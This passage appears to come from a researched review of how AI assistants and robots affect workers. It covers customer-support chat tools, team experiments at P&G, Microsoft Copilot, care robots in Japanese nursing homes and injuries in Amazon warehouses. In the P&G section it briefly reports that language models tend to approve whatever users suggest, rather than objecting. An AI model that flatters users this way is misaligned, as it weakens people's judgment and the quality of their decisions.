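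Only two people trained staff to use the tool, in small groups, so members of the same team started at different times. In October 2020 about 5 per cent of a typical team had it, and by January 2021 about 70 per cent did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers' results before and after they got the tool, with staff who didn't have it as controls. Managers might have given it first to people who were already improving, so the researchers repeated the analysis using the date when anyone on the worker's team first got the tool instead of the worker's own date. The effect on speed stayed about the same, and the effect on problems solved got larger.

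Staff with the tool solved 15 per cent more problems an hour, up from about 2.0 to 2.3. Chats got 8.5 per cent shorter, and staff handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and the customer satisfaction score barely changed.

Nearly all the gain went to less skilled and newer workers. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no clear gain. People in their first month improved most, and those with more than a year's experience did not improve. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not.

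The pattern fits the idea that the tool passed on know-how. Less skilled staff changed their wording more than top performers did, and the two groups' messages became more alike. The tool saved the most time, 14 per cent, on moderately rare problems. It saved less on the most common problems, which staff already knew how to solve, and on the rarest, for which it had few past chats to draw on.

Staff also seem to have learned from the tool. When it crashed, people who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. The Polish colonoscopy study found the opposite, perhaps because this tool shows people how to do the task, while the colonoscopy system points to the answer. But the crash data are noisy. Chats were 15 to 25 per cent shorter than the average before the tool arrived during crashes,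 and only 10 to 15 per cent shorter when it was working, probably because the few chats that fell within crashes were easier.

The tool served the best staff poorly, as the economists' account of expertise-levelling would predict. It was trained on their chats, but they got no extra pay for that. Once they had it, their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly, yet they followed more of its suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if the best people stop working out their own answers, future versions will have fewer good new examples to learn from. They also estimate that the company could now handle the same number of problems with 12 per cent fewer working hours. Their data don't show whether it cut jobs.

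### Happier customers, and fewer calls for the manager

The support chats contain plenty of swearing and messages typed in capitals. The researchers used software to rate the tone of each message from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). After staff got the tool, customers' tone improved by 0.18 points, about half a standard deviation. The staff's own tone, which was already very friendly, hardly changed. Customers had asked to speak to a manager in about 6 per cent of chats, and this share fell by almost a quarter.

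Staff turnover also fell. About 25 per cent of workers with less than six months' experience would normally have left, and the rate was about 10 percentage points lower with the tool. This evidence is weaker than the rest because a worker leaves only once, so the researchers couldn't compare the same person before and after getting the tool. Managers may also have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

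The effect on communication between colleagues is harder to judge. Workers asked for a manager less often, and both sides probably welcomed this, because a request slightly humiliates the worker and interrupts the manager. But a newcomer may learn from watching a manager rescue a chat. Managers also held a weekly one-to-one session with each worker, though they often had time only to point to a weak number, such as slow handling times. The tool gives specific advice during most chats, so it could easily replace much of this coaching. The study didn't record whether the sessions got shorter or whether staff asked each other fewer questions. These workers already worked individually, so they had less teamwork to lose than nursing home staff.

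A newer experiment weakens the evidence that customers benefit. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied support staff at Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, where two of the six researchers work. The staff handle refunds, returns and late deliveries, often in several chats at once. Alibaba randomly chose which of them got an assistant, based on its own Qwen models, that suggests a diagnosis and a solution. Chats got faster and customers gave higher ratings, but just as many came back within three days with the same problem, so a company that looked only at ratings would have overestimated the assistant. Customers also contributed less to the chats, writing shorter and simpler messages, sending fewer photos and more often replying with a brief "yes".

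The Taobao experiment also found clearer harm to the best staff. Among the fifth with the highest ratings before the experiment, ratings fell, and more customers were dissatisfied or came back with the same problem. When these workers used the assistant, they spent longer away from the chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted routines that already worked well. Because Alibaba assigned the assistant at random, this is stronger evidence than the small declines at the software company. Staff could already ignore the suggestions, so an employer would do better to measure the effect separately for its best people and take the tool away from those it slows down.

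### A human colleague or an AI

P&G normally starts a new product with a very small team that includes people from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side. Dell'Acqua and colleagues spent a year with the company designing a one-day remote workshop that copied this routine, and they registered their plan before collecting data. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side, who met by video. Each participant or pair took on a real problem from their own business unit, wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts who didn't know who had used AI then scored the proposals out of 10.

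The table gives the average quality of the proposals, in standard deviations above those of people who worked alone without AI.

| | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | +0.24 |
| With AI | +0.37 | +0.39 |

A person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI improved the work of people working alone by 0.37, but the work of pairs by only 0.15. The researchers therefore estimate that about 40 per cent of the gain for people working alone came from help that pairs also need, and that the other 60 per cent replaced a colleague's contribution. They call this split indicative because pairs and individuals use AI differently.

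The experiment is good evidence that AI can make up for a missing colleague, but the data are too noisy to show that a colleague adds nothing once AI is there. The bottom row puts the second person's contribution with AI at only 0.02, but a rough calculation from the paper's standard errors gives a range of −0.20 to +0.24. The top of that range is what a colleague added without AI.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues see another reason to keep teams, because pairs with AI were the most likely to produce outstanding work. About 15 per cent of the pairs' proposals were in the top tenth, compared with 7.7 per cent for individuals with AI and 5.8 per cent for individuals without. But a pair uses two people's time, and two people working separately with AI would have about a 14.8 per cent chance of producing at least one top proposal (1 − 0.923²). For the same number of working hours, the company would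 do about as well either way, though it would have to read twice as many proposals if people worked separately.

### What AI did to expertise and judgment

Without AI, R&D staff who worked alone proposed technical solutions, and commercial staff who worked alone proposed ideas about marketing or selling. With AI, this difference disappeared, and both groups' proposals ranged from technical to commercial. AI also helped people whose jobs seldom involve new products. Working alone with AI, they did about as well as pairs in which at least one person regularly worked on new products.

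Pairs without AI tended to write proposals that were either technical or commercial, probably because one partner dominated. Pairs with AI wrote more proposals that fell between the two. AI seems to have helped partners combine their expertise, though this is inferred from how the proposals were distributed between technical and commercial, and the change was moderate.

A balanced proposal may still contain a mistake that a specialist would catch. The experts also rated each proposal's feasibility, with similar results, but they were judging proposals on paper. For example, a marketing manager can use AI to describe a plausible new toothpaste, but an R&D colleague may remember that the company tried the same ingredient four years ago and it stained.

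Pairs without AI were also better at choosing among ideas. They picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI and 20 per cent for choosing at random. The final proposals with AI were still better, because all five ideas were better to begin with. One explanation in the paper is that language models tend to approve of whatever the user suggests, while a human colleague objects. The experiment didn't test this, but many participants kept more than 75 per cent of the AI's sentences in their final proposal, which suggests that they weren't objecting much themselves.

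### How people felt about it

Participants rated their feelings before and after the task. Compared with people working alone without AI, enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose by 0.27 standard deviations more in pairs, 0.46 more among people working alone with AI, and 0.64 more in pairs with AI. AI also reduced anxiety, frustration and distress by about 0.23 standard deviations, while a human partner did not. The paper concludes that AI can fill part of the social and motivational role of a teammate.

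This conclusion goes too far, because the questions measured how people felt at the end of an unusual day, and a person can finish a day excited without having got to know or trust anyone. Participants had also signed up to learn about AI, so those who spent the day without it had some reason to be less enthusiastic. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that these are immediate reactions, and that some friction between colleagues is useful. Most of the partners hardly knew each other, so the experiment can't show what happens when members of a long-standing team start taking their questions to a chatbot.

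### Messages to a human and to a machine

Ju and Aral recorded what people and their partners wrote to each other. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report, working on a shared screen with a chat window. The partner was either another participant or an AI, which could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but could not submit an advertisement. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. Of those with an AI partner, 94.5 per cent identified it correctly, compared with only 57.4 per cent of those with a human partner.

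People with an AI partner submitted 5.8 advertisements each, 50 per cent more than the 3.9 each that people with a human partner submitted. A pair of humans still submitted more in total (7.6) than one human with an AI. Replacing the second person with AI therefore reduced output by about a quarter and halved the labour.

Because nobody in the experiment worked alone, it can't show whether the 50 per cent difference arose because AI helped people or because human partners slowed each other down. A person with no partner might also have made 5.8 advertisements, in which case the AI added nothing. Ju and Aral acknowledge this and rely on other studies to argue that AI was a "partial substitute" for a human collaborator. The P&G experiment, which did include people working alone, supports their argument, but it measured quality on a different task.

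Other people rated the text of advertisements made with AI about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images about 0.1 points lower. The texts written with AI also resembled each other more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them nearly 5 million times. Overall, the advertisements made with AI and those made without it performed about equally well.

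The conversations differed more than the results:

- People sent 56 per cent more messages to an AI partner than to a human one.
- Messages about the task, such as suggestions, instructions and plans, made up a 24 per cent larger share of the total.
- Social and emotional messages, such as an apology for being slow, made up a 19 per cent smaller share.
- People made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. The AI wrote 58 per cent of it, whereas human partners wrote half each on average.

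People with an AI partner moved from writing towards giving instructions. They still sent roughly a quarter more personal messages than people with a human partner, because they sent 56 per cent more messages overall and the personal share was only 19 per cent smaller (1.56 × 0.81 = 1.26). This figure is approximate because the shares are averages over participants, some of whom wrote far more than others. However, all of those personal messages went to a machine that will not retain them next month.

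Among human pairs, a 10-percentage-point larger share of personal messages was associated with about 0.4 more advertisements submitted per person. Among people with an AI partner, a larger share was associated with no extra output and with lower-rated work. Nobody was assigned to be chatty, so human pairs who got on well may simply have worked better. Still, small talk may help two people work together, and AI removes the need for it only by replacing one of them. Managers who see AI mainly as a way to cut out small talk therefore have reason to be cautious.

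A forty-minute experiment with strangers also leaves out most of what colleagues do for each other. When a new care worker asks software how to calm a resident, the answer may come faster than a colleague's would, but the colleague doesn't find out that the newcomer is struggling and has no reason to check on them an hour later. None of the four experiments counted how often colleagues asked each other for help, and surveys about loneliness or whether people intend to ask for help are weaker evidence.

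### Less time on email, the same time in meetings

Of these experiments, the one by Dillon and colleagues best shows what happens to contact at work, because the people studied kept their usual jobs and colleagues. The experiment tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts an AI assistant into email, documents and video meetings. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time, and gave out at least 50 by lottery among volunteers. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, and three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. The researchers used activity logs, which record how long people spent on an activity but not what they wrote or said.

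| | Average before | Effect of getting a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours, hours a week | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Email conversations replied to, per week | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Video meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hours until a shared document was finished | 288 | −42 | −73 |
| Hours until a document with one author was finished | 158 | +1 | +1 |

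The changes in email hours and shared documents are unlikely to be chance. The changes in conversations, meetings and single-author documents could easily be.

The last column uses the lottery as an instrumental variable. Winning a licence raised the share of people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks by about 36 percentage points. If the whole saving of 1.3 hours came from these additional users, they saved 3.6 hours each (1.3 ÷ 0.36), or 31 per cent of their email time. Some of the saving probably came from people who used Copilot less often, so 3.6 hours is likely too high.

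People answered about as many email conversations as before, so the time they saved must have come from reading and writing faster. Copilot can summarise long exchanges, so some people were probably reading summaries of what colleagues had written. The logs can't show whether they missed anything. Regular users had about four more hours a week free of email, in blocks of at least half an hour, according to the logs.

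Meetings barely changed, even though people used Copilot most in them, where it could transcribe and summarise the discussion and answer questions about what had been said. Dillon and colleagues prefer the explanation that anyone can change how they handle their own inbox, but shortening a meeting takes the agreement of everyone in it. The typical licence holder had only one close colleague with Copilot. They also consider whether better records made meetings more useful, so that people held more of them and cancelled out any time saved. In that case the mix of meetings should have changed, and it hardly did.

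This is a sensible account, but the evidence for it is indirect. If coordination were the obstacle, meetings should have changed more where more colleagues had Copilot, and they didn't. But even in those teams only 37 per cent of close colleagues had it, so this was a weak test. The data do show that regular use cut meeting time by at most a couple of minutes a week, and may have increased it by up to 24.

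Shared documents are the clearest case in these experiments of AI helping a team. Regular users finished documents with several authors about three days sooner, out of an average of twelve, but were no faster at those they wrote alone. The researchers suggest that people were comfortable using AI to keep track of colleagues' edits and outstanding tasks, and less comfortable letting it draft their work. If so, AI helped colleagues keep up with each other without replacing any of them.

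People with a Copilot licence used it in 75 per cent of weeks at the firm with the highest use and 6 per cent at the firm with the lowest. A person's firm predicted use much better than their type of work did, which suggests that training and managers matter a good deal. Meetings may also change once a whole department has Copilot, because people can then skip a meeting and read the summary. A firm could test this by giving Copilot to entire departments in random order.

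## Workplace records: robots, injuries and staffing

The experiments in offices and call centres tested software over a few months at most. Robots stay in a workplace for years, and most of the evidence on them comes from staffing surveys and injury logs that cover many sites. Two of the best-studied cases are nursing homes in Japan and Amazon's warehouses in the United States. In both, machines took over some of the heaviest tasks and workers still did the rest.

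### Care robots in Japan

Japanese nursing homes struggle to find staff. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, barely more than the average minimum wage of 902 yen, and many hurt their backs lifting residents. Since 2015 the national government has given regional governments money they can use to subsidize care robots, typically covering half the price, up to about $1,000 each. The official definition of a robot includes any machine that senses, decides and acts, even a bed sensor that raises an alarm.

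In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 homes, 26 per cent of which had at least one robot.

| Type of robot | What it does | Share of homes with one |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed, falls or needs help | 14.9% |
| Transfer aid | Helps staff lift a resident, for example as a powered suit that the care worker wears | 7.7% |
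| Mobility | Helps a resident walk, bathe or use the toilet | 5.3% |
| Communication | Talks to residents or comforts them | 2.8% |

The first two types assist care workers in the same sense as the night-shift examples, if the home keeps its rounds and its staff. The other two mostly serve residents directly and could replace some of their contact with care workers.

### Homes that added robots

Three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, ran their own surveys of nursing homes in early 2020 and 2022 and followed the 265 that answered both. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), they found that homes with more robots also had more staff and kept them longer. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number went with only about 3 per cent more care staff, or 1.2 people, according to their summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank.

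Residents mostly did better too. Homes with more robots restrained residents less often, and fewer residents had pressure ulcers, which are sores from lying too long in one position. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports a 26 per cent drop in ulcers and a 7 per cent drop in night-time falls. Monitoring robots had the strongest link with these improvements, which makes sense because staff have less reason to tie residents to their beds if an alarm will sound when they climb out. Mobility robots, however, were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more by themselves.

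Lee and colleagues also report that care workers moved their effort towards "human touch" tasks as robots took on a larger share of lifting, moving and monitoring. Advocates of assistive design most hope for this result, but the surveys asked homes how much of each task robots did, and nobody timed how long staff spent with residents. When a hoist does the lifting, a care worker may sit and talk with the resident or go and lift somebody else.

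These results are associations, and homes that buy robots differ from homes that don't. In the 2017 survey, 59 per cent of homes with robots were trying to raise wages to keep staff, against 45 per cent of homes without them. Homes with robots were also more likely to have a human resources manager. Lee and colleagues adjust only for the differences they measured.

### What the subsidies reveal

The study of 857 homes addresses this problem by using regional subsidies as an instrumental variable. Some regional governments planned to subsidise many robots and others none, and homes in regions that planned more subsidies were more likely to buy them. The table shows the result alongside an ordinary comparison of homes with and without robots, adjusted for size, residents' needs, management and local conditions.

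| Outcome | Ordinary comparison | Using the subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4% (could be chance) | +28% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% (could be chance) | −8% (could be chance) |
| Care workers on other contracts | +8% (could be chance) | About double |
| Homes calling staff retention a problem | −2 points (could be chance) | −26 points |

Eggleston and colleagues suspect that the ordinary comparison gives too low an estimate because homes that couldn't hire enough people were the ones that adopted robots. That is plausible, but a sixfold difference in the estimate for care workers needs closer examination.

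The average region planned to subsidise about one robot for every five homes. By the study's figures, homes there were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a robot than homes in regions that planned no subsidies. If robots raise the number of care workers by 28 per cent, homes in the average region should have had about 2.5 per cent more care workers than homes in regions without subsidies, or one extra person on a staff of 42. The method attributes this difference entirely to the 9 homes in 100 that bought robots because of the subsidy, so it multiplies the difference by about 11. A 1 per cent regional difference in staffing with some other cause would therefore add about 11 percentage points to the estimate.

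The economists tried to rule out other causes. They adjusted for whether a region also paid to recruit staff, the obvious worry, and found that regions with and without robot subsidies had similar labour markets. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly credible, but its size is much less certain.

The larger headcount also may not have meant more hours of care. All of the growth came from people on temporary or part-time contracts, and the survey did not record how long anyone worked. Eggleston and colleagues accept that total hours may not have changed, if homes replaced one full-time worker with several part-timers. The government sets the fees, the homes were about 97 per cent full, and those with robots had no measurable rise in revenue, so they could hardly have paid for a quarter more hours of work.

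Earlier versions of the study had different results. A seminar summary from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported little effect on total staffing and more turnover among regular care workers. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that robots make staff easier to keep. Both versions show a shift towards more flexible contracts.

### Who gains in the nursing home

Managers gain most clearly, because they can fill shifts they could not fill before. People who want only a few shifts a week also clearly gain, as do residents who no longer spend the night in restraints.

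Regular staff benefited less. Their numbers did not rise, and a 2021 working-paper version of the subsidy study found that robots lowered the monthly pay of regular nurses. The economists took this as a sign of lighter work. If the nurses were working fewer night shifts, for instance, some may have welcomed the change and others may have missed the money. Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, describing the 265-home study, says robots were associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced employees and less demand for experienced ones. That looks like expertise-levelling, since a bed sensor lets a newcomer know which residents are likely to get up in the night, as an experienced care worker already does.

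Residents' contact with staff could improve or worsen. Lower turnover means they see more familiar faces, but having many more part-timers means each resident deals with more people, for less time each. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 42 per cent of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots eased the psychological burden, and 32 per cent said they visited residents' rooms less often.

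*Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a Japanese case study of lifting equipment, mentions reports that about half the care facilities with robotic equipment don't use it effectively. The anthropologist James Wright, who did fieldwork in a Japanese care home, found that robots there made extra work for staff.

### Robots in Amazon's warehouses

In an ordinary Amazon warehouse, workers walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete to fetch and store goods. In a robotic one, low wheeled robots carry the shelves to workers who stand at fixed stations. The worker takes or adds an item, and the robot leaves. Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

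In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023) studied injury records from 141 Amazon centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotic centres had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries (those that made someone miss work) but 77 per cent more non-severe ones.

The first figure is expected when machines do the long walks and heavy carrying. The second appears to come from the work left to people. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* reports an analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting", but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere, and they described burning out or "zoning out" from the repetition.

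If pace is the cause, the extra injuries should mostly be sprains and strains, and they should cluster in the busiest weeks. Burtch and colleagues tested this by measuring how sprains and strains changed at peak times such as Black Friday and Prime Day, relative to cuts, fractures and bruises, and then comparing that difference between robotic and ordinary centres. Peak weeks bring longer hours and new recruits everywhere, but this method removes the effect of anything that changes all injuries or all centres equally. Sprains and strains still rose more at the robotic centres.

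### Two meanings of a serious injury

Union and press reports are more negative. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 54 per cent more than its non-robotic sites. Anway, a Harvard law student who reviewed three such investigations, also cites a warehouse in Tracy, California, where the rate of serious injuries almost quadrupled within four years of the robots' introduction.

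These figures and the 40 per cent fall use different definitions of a serious injury, so they may not conflict. The unions and journalists count an injury as serious if the worker needs days off or a restricted job, often called light duty. In the study of 141 centres, an injury that leads to light duty but no missed work is non-severe. A sore shoulder that moves a worker to a desk for a fortnight is therefore serious in the unions' figures and non-severe in the study.

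Some invented figures for a centre without robots show how much difference this makes, if the study's percentages apply to each kind of injury:

| Injuries per 100 workers | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Worker misses days | 2.0 | 1.2 (40% fewer) |
| Worker moves to light duty | 3.0 | 5.3 (77% more) |
| "Serious" by the unions' definition | 5.0 | 6.5 (30% more) |

Both conclusions can therefore be true of the same building. The unions' rate rises if there are initially more than about half as many light-duty injuries as lost-time injuries. But a 54 per cent rise would require about four light-duty injuries for every lost-time one. If the ratio was lower, something else contributed to the gap.

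Part of the gap may come from other differences between robotic and ordinary sites. Suppose Amazon put robots into its busiest warehouses first, and injuries there fell from 9 to 8 per 100 workers while other sites stayed at 6. The robotic sites would then have an injury rate a third higher, even though the robots had prevented injuries. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. The injury rate at Tracy rose after the robots arrived, but rates were rising across the company, and reporters tend to pick the worst case.

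### Amazon's reply

Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries, and of injuries that caused lost working time, than its other sites. According to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), the company calls the critics' findings flawed and out of date, and says its worldwide recordable injury rate has fallen by 43 per cent since 2019 and its lost-time injury rate by 70 per cent.

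Amazon's objection about dates is fair, since the academic study and the unions' comparison both end by 2020. But its own 2022 figures are also a simple comparison between sites, so they have the same weakness as the unions'. Lost-time injuries have also fallen much faster than injuries overall. This may be because fewer people are getting badly hurt, or because more injured workers are getting light duty instead of time at home. The Nation (2024) reports that Amazon's light-duty rate was 5.1 per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. Amazon responds that reporting categories are subjective and that its competitors use different codes.

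How much Amazon's injury rate has fallen also depends on the starting year. Press investigations put its serious-injury rate at 7.7 per 100 workers in 2019 and 5.9 in 2020, so a comparison starting in 2019 includes that drop. The unions count from 2021, when Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025) reports that the 2024 rate was more than 80 per cent above that goal.

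Light duty also complicates the academic study. If robotic centres have more seated or gentle work to offer injured people, they will record fewer missed days and more non-severe injuries even if people get hurt just as often. That could explain some of both percentages, though not the extra sprains at peak times. A Senate panel has also alleged that Amazon manipulates its injury data (Axios, *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges*, 2024). Under-recording would distort the percentages if it were more common at one kind of site, but not if it were equally common everywhere.

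### Factory robots

Factories worldwide installed about 50,000 industrial robots in 1993 and 400,000 in 2017. *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American areas whose industries adopted many robots with areas whose industries adopted few. Areas where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers, but also more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems.

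In Germany, the same researchers followed individual workers over time. Greater exposure to robots was associated with physically lighter jobs and a 5 per cent fall in disability, and they found no significant effect on mental health. German workers have more protection against dismissal, so the harm to mental health in America may have come more from losing jobs, or fearing job loss, than from working beside robots. Injuries may have fallen in America because robots made jobs safer, or because they eliminated the dangerous jobs and left the safe ones in the count.

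Neither result is very informative about collaborative robots, which are light and slow enough to share a workbench with a person without a safety fence. Counts of industrial robots generally don't separate them from other robots. The warehouse evidence may be a better guide, because there too a person and a machine take turns at the same job, and one has to wait for the other.

### Pace and variety are choices

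In 2018, Candace Dixon filled shelves at an Amazon warehouse where robots brought the shelves to her. Managers set her quota at one item every 11 seconds, or about 330 an hour, and a timer tracked the seconds between scans. After two months and nearly 100,000 items, she had bulging discs in her back and could barely climb stairs.

A simple formula separates the two:

strain per hour = strain per item × items per hour

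Anway cites the New York Times as reporting that targets rose from around 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400 after the robots came. If robots halve the strain of each item by ending the walking, strain per hour at 300 items would be 50 per cent higher than before. At 200 items it would be the same as before, with twice the output from each worker. At 150 it would be a quarter lower, with 50 per cent more output. High speeds are probably harder on workers than this calculation suggests, because muscles need time to recover and walking used to provide some. But a company that buys the robots still has to choose how fast people work with them.

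Washington State's labour regulator cited several Amazon sites for making people do repetitive lifting so fast that it put them at risk of injury, according to GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon’s warehouses more efficient*. Leif Jentoft, whose company makes robotic picking arms, told Supply Chain Dive that the pressure to work fast comes from customers' demand for fast delivery. That may be so, but a company can also meet that demand by employing more people.

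Employers also choose how varied the work is. An ordinary warehouse job mixes walking, reaching, lifting and pushing a cart. Once robots do the walking, the worker repeats one movement for a shift of 10 hours or more. Amazon's newer robot Vulcan handles items on the highest and lowest shelves, which spares people the ladder and the stooping but leaves them with the middle shelves all day. An extra rest break or rotation between jobs would not require a different robot. The federal safety agency had recommended both, and Amazon has tried them, but it had not introduced them widely when reporters investigated in 2020, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon warehouses robots higher injury rates report reveal*.

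Japanese nursing homes had less reason than Amazon to speed up their workers. Amazon earns more with every additional parcel, but the homes' fees were fixed and their beds were full, so getting residents out of bed twice as fast would have earned them nothing extra. A home could still raise the pace by giving each night worker more rooms to cover once sensors were installed. Japanese law limits this by requiring one care worker or nurse for every three residents, but the average home had more than twice that many, so most could have cut many staff without breaking the law. Homes probably held back because residents could choose another home and because staff would be hard to keep if the job became harder.

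## Observation on site: robots in care homes, pharmacies and operating theatres

The Japanese surveys record how many robots and care workers a home has, but not what happens when a care worker goes to fetch the lifting robot. Ethnographers can see this because they spend months in one place, watching people work, talking to them and often joining in. They also see who ends up doing the jobs that nobody logs, such as wiping down a machine. Managers who fill in questionnaires may not know about this work. In one British hospital pharmacy, a manager who had welcomed a robot admitted that the managers had not noticed how hard it was making life for the staff who loaded it.

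On-site studies can give a very different picture of robots from the usual one. Sergeeva (2025), in *Robots en nuestra niebla*, contrasts accounts of robots in use with popular images of ever more capable machines. But a researcher can observe only a few sites, and those may be unusual.

### A care home tries three robots

Wright (2023), in *Robots Won't Save Japan*, describes a publicly funded care home south of Tokyo, which he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Nearly all of them had dementia or a serious physical disability. Wright spent seven months there. He first watched how staff worked without robots, then followed the home's six-week trials of three machines, and stayed to see what happened after the machines had gone.

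| Robot | What it does | Intended saving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Lifts a person out of a bed or wheelchair | Care workers' backs | Staff rejected it, perhaps more firmly than the other two |
| Paro | A furry seal that responds to touch and sound | Time spent comforting and occupying residents | One resident grew very attached to it, and staff disagreed about whether that was good |
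| Pepper | A humanoid that talks, gestures and leads exercises | Time spent on recreation | Residents got little from it unless staff joined in |

Hug, a lifting robot, should have been the easiest to like, since many of the care workers reported back pain. Wright told the anthropologist Jason Danely, in Danely's *Relatives and Robots*, that over 80 per cent did. Allison, reviewing *Robots Won't Save Japan*, gives 58 per cent, perhaps from a different question, and puts the number of lifts at 400 a day. Marshall (2023), reviewing the same book, reports that each resident who needed lifting needed it eight times a day, so the 400 would be the total for the whole home, for about 50 residents.

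At that volume, small delays add up. A care worker had to move Hug to the resident before every lift, and it was too big for some of the rooms and corridors, where it caused traffic jams. If Hug added only two minutes to each lift, the home would need another 13 hours of work a day.

The staff objected to Hug mainly because they wanted to care for people with their own hands, not because of time. One said that using the robot meant moving residents "like a piece of luggage". Staff and residents also joked and gossiped during transfers, but with Hug the care worker attended to the machine and the two talked less.

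This is good evidence of what the staff valued, but it doesn't settle whether the home should have kept lifting by hand. British law has required employers since 1992 to avoid or reduce manual lifting that risks injury, and nurses in Britain routinely use hoists, so people can get used to them. Wright could also interview only the care workers who were still at Sakura, which left out anyone who had already gone because of a back injury.

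### The work of looking after the machines

Pepper led exercise sessions, and the manager was keen for it to sing the national anthem or local songs, since singing was a large part of life at Sakura. Staff couldn't choose the songs on the trial model. Someone had to stand with the residents and encourage them, so the sessions still took up a care worker's time. Years later, a columnist for the Taipei Times (2026) saw much the same thing in a Japanese care home. A Pepper, which its maker has since discontinued, was slumped in a corner until someone restarted it for an exercise class, where a human handler did the same movements beside it.

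All three robots needed cleaning, storing, updating and moving around. In an earlier article, Wright concludes that they "displaced rather than replaced" human labour. Care workers spent less effort on the skilled work of talking to residents and getting to know them, and more on handling equipment. This also matters for safety, because experienced care workers often notice a small change in how a resident behaves before an illness shows.

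The manager decided that none of the robots had saved enough time, and the home gave them up. Staff at Sakura did accept other technology. They already kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which took over the floors nobody wanted to clean.

The vacuum cleaners are designed to replace workers and Hug to assist them, since a care worker operates it and stays with the resident. Sakura kept the vacuum cleaners and rejected Hug. The staff seem to have cared more about whether a machine came between them and the residents than about whether it replaced or assisted them.

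The robots' designers could have learned this early by asking the people who would use the machines. Wright also spent three months with the engineers who ran the government's care robot project, and found that they had very little contact with those users. One engineer doubted that robots were a practical solution. Marshall reports that the national government had spent more than $300 million on care robots by 2018, when the worldwide market for them was worth $48 million.

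### Was the seal a failure?

A resident called Ito, who had dementia and loved animals, formed a strong bond with Paro. She wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought the bond was good for her. Others found it distasteful and worried that it was making her dementia worse by drawing her into a world of her own.

Hundt (2024), a robotics researcher, argues in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics* that Paro may have done better than this account suggests. Hundt admires the book but objects that it describes residents' behaviour from the outside and hardly considers their point of view. Ito may have found the seal calming. She may also have found the common room too loud and been glad of an excuse to leave. In that case, a staff member who took Paro away to make her socialise would have removed a source of relief. In another study,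 hospital patients with dementia described joy, friendship and social connection with Paro.

Hundt can't know what Ito felt either. Hundt compares Ito's behaviour with that of autistic people who need time alone, and says the comparison might not apply to anyone in the book. But the criticism of the evidence is sound. The manager judged Paro by whether it saved staff time, and the worried care workers judged it by whether Ito talked to people. Neither test measured whether she was happier. An observer could have recorded her mood on days with and without the seal, even if she couldn't explain it herself.

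None of this means that a home should buy a robot. Hundt lists the cost, extra work for staff, stigma and infection risk as drawbacks, and wants researchers to compare robots with alternatives that don't involve one, which for Ito might have been a cat.

### Why the surveys look better

Wright's account seems to contradict the survey evidence that Japanese care homes with robots have more staff, keep them more easily and restrain residents less, but there are several ways both could be right.

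The type of robot matters most. The surveys found the strongest links with monitoring robots, and Sakura's trials didn't include one. A bed sensor needs no fetching and doesn't replace touch or conversation. Lifting and talking robots were much less common in the surveys, so even if they worked as badly everywhere as they did at Sakura, they would barely affect the averages.

Homes that bought robots, often with a subsidy, presumably picked ones that suited their buildings and staff. Sakura only tried its robots, and six weeks may be too short to learn to use a machine well. But more time doesn't always help. Wright interviewed managers and staff at several homes that had bought robots and found that people had largely stopped using them within a few months. If that was common, some homes counted in the surveys as having robots weren't using them, and something else must explain part of their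 better results. Vogt and Koenig point out that many Japanese care facilities try more than one remedy for labour shortages at once, such as hiring from abroad as well as buying devices.

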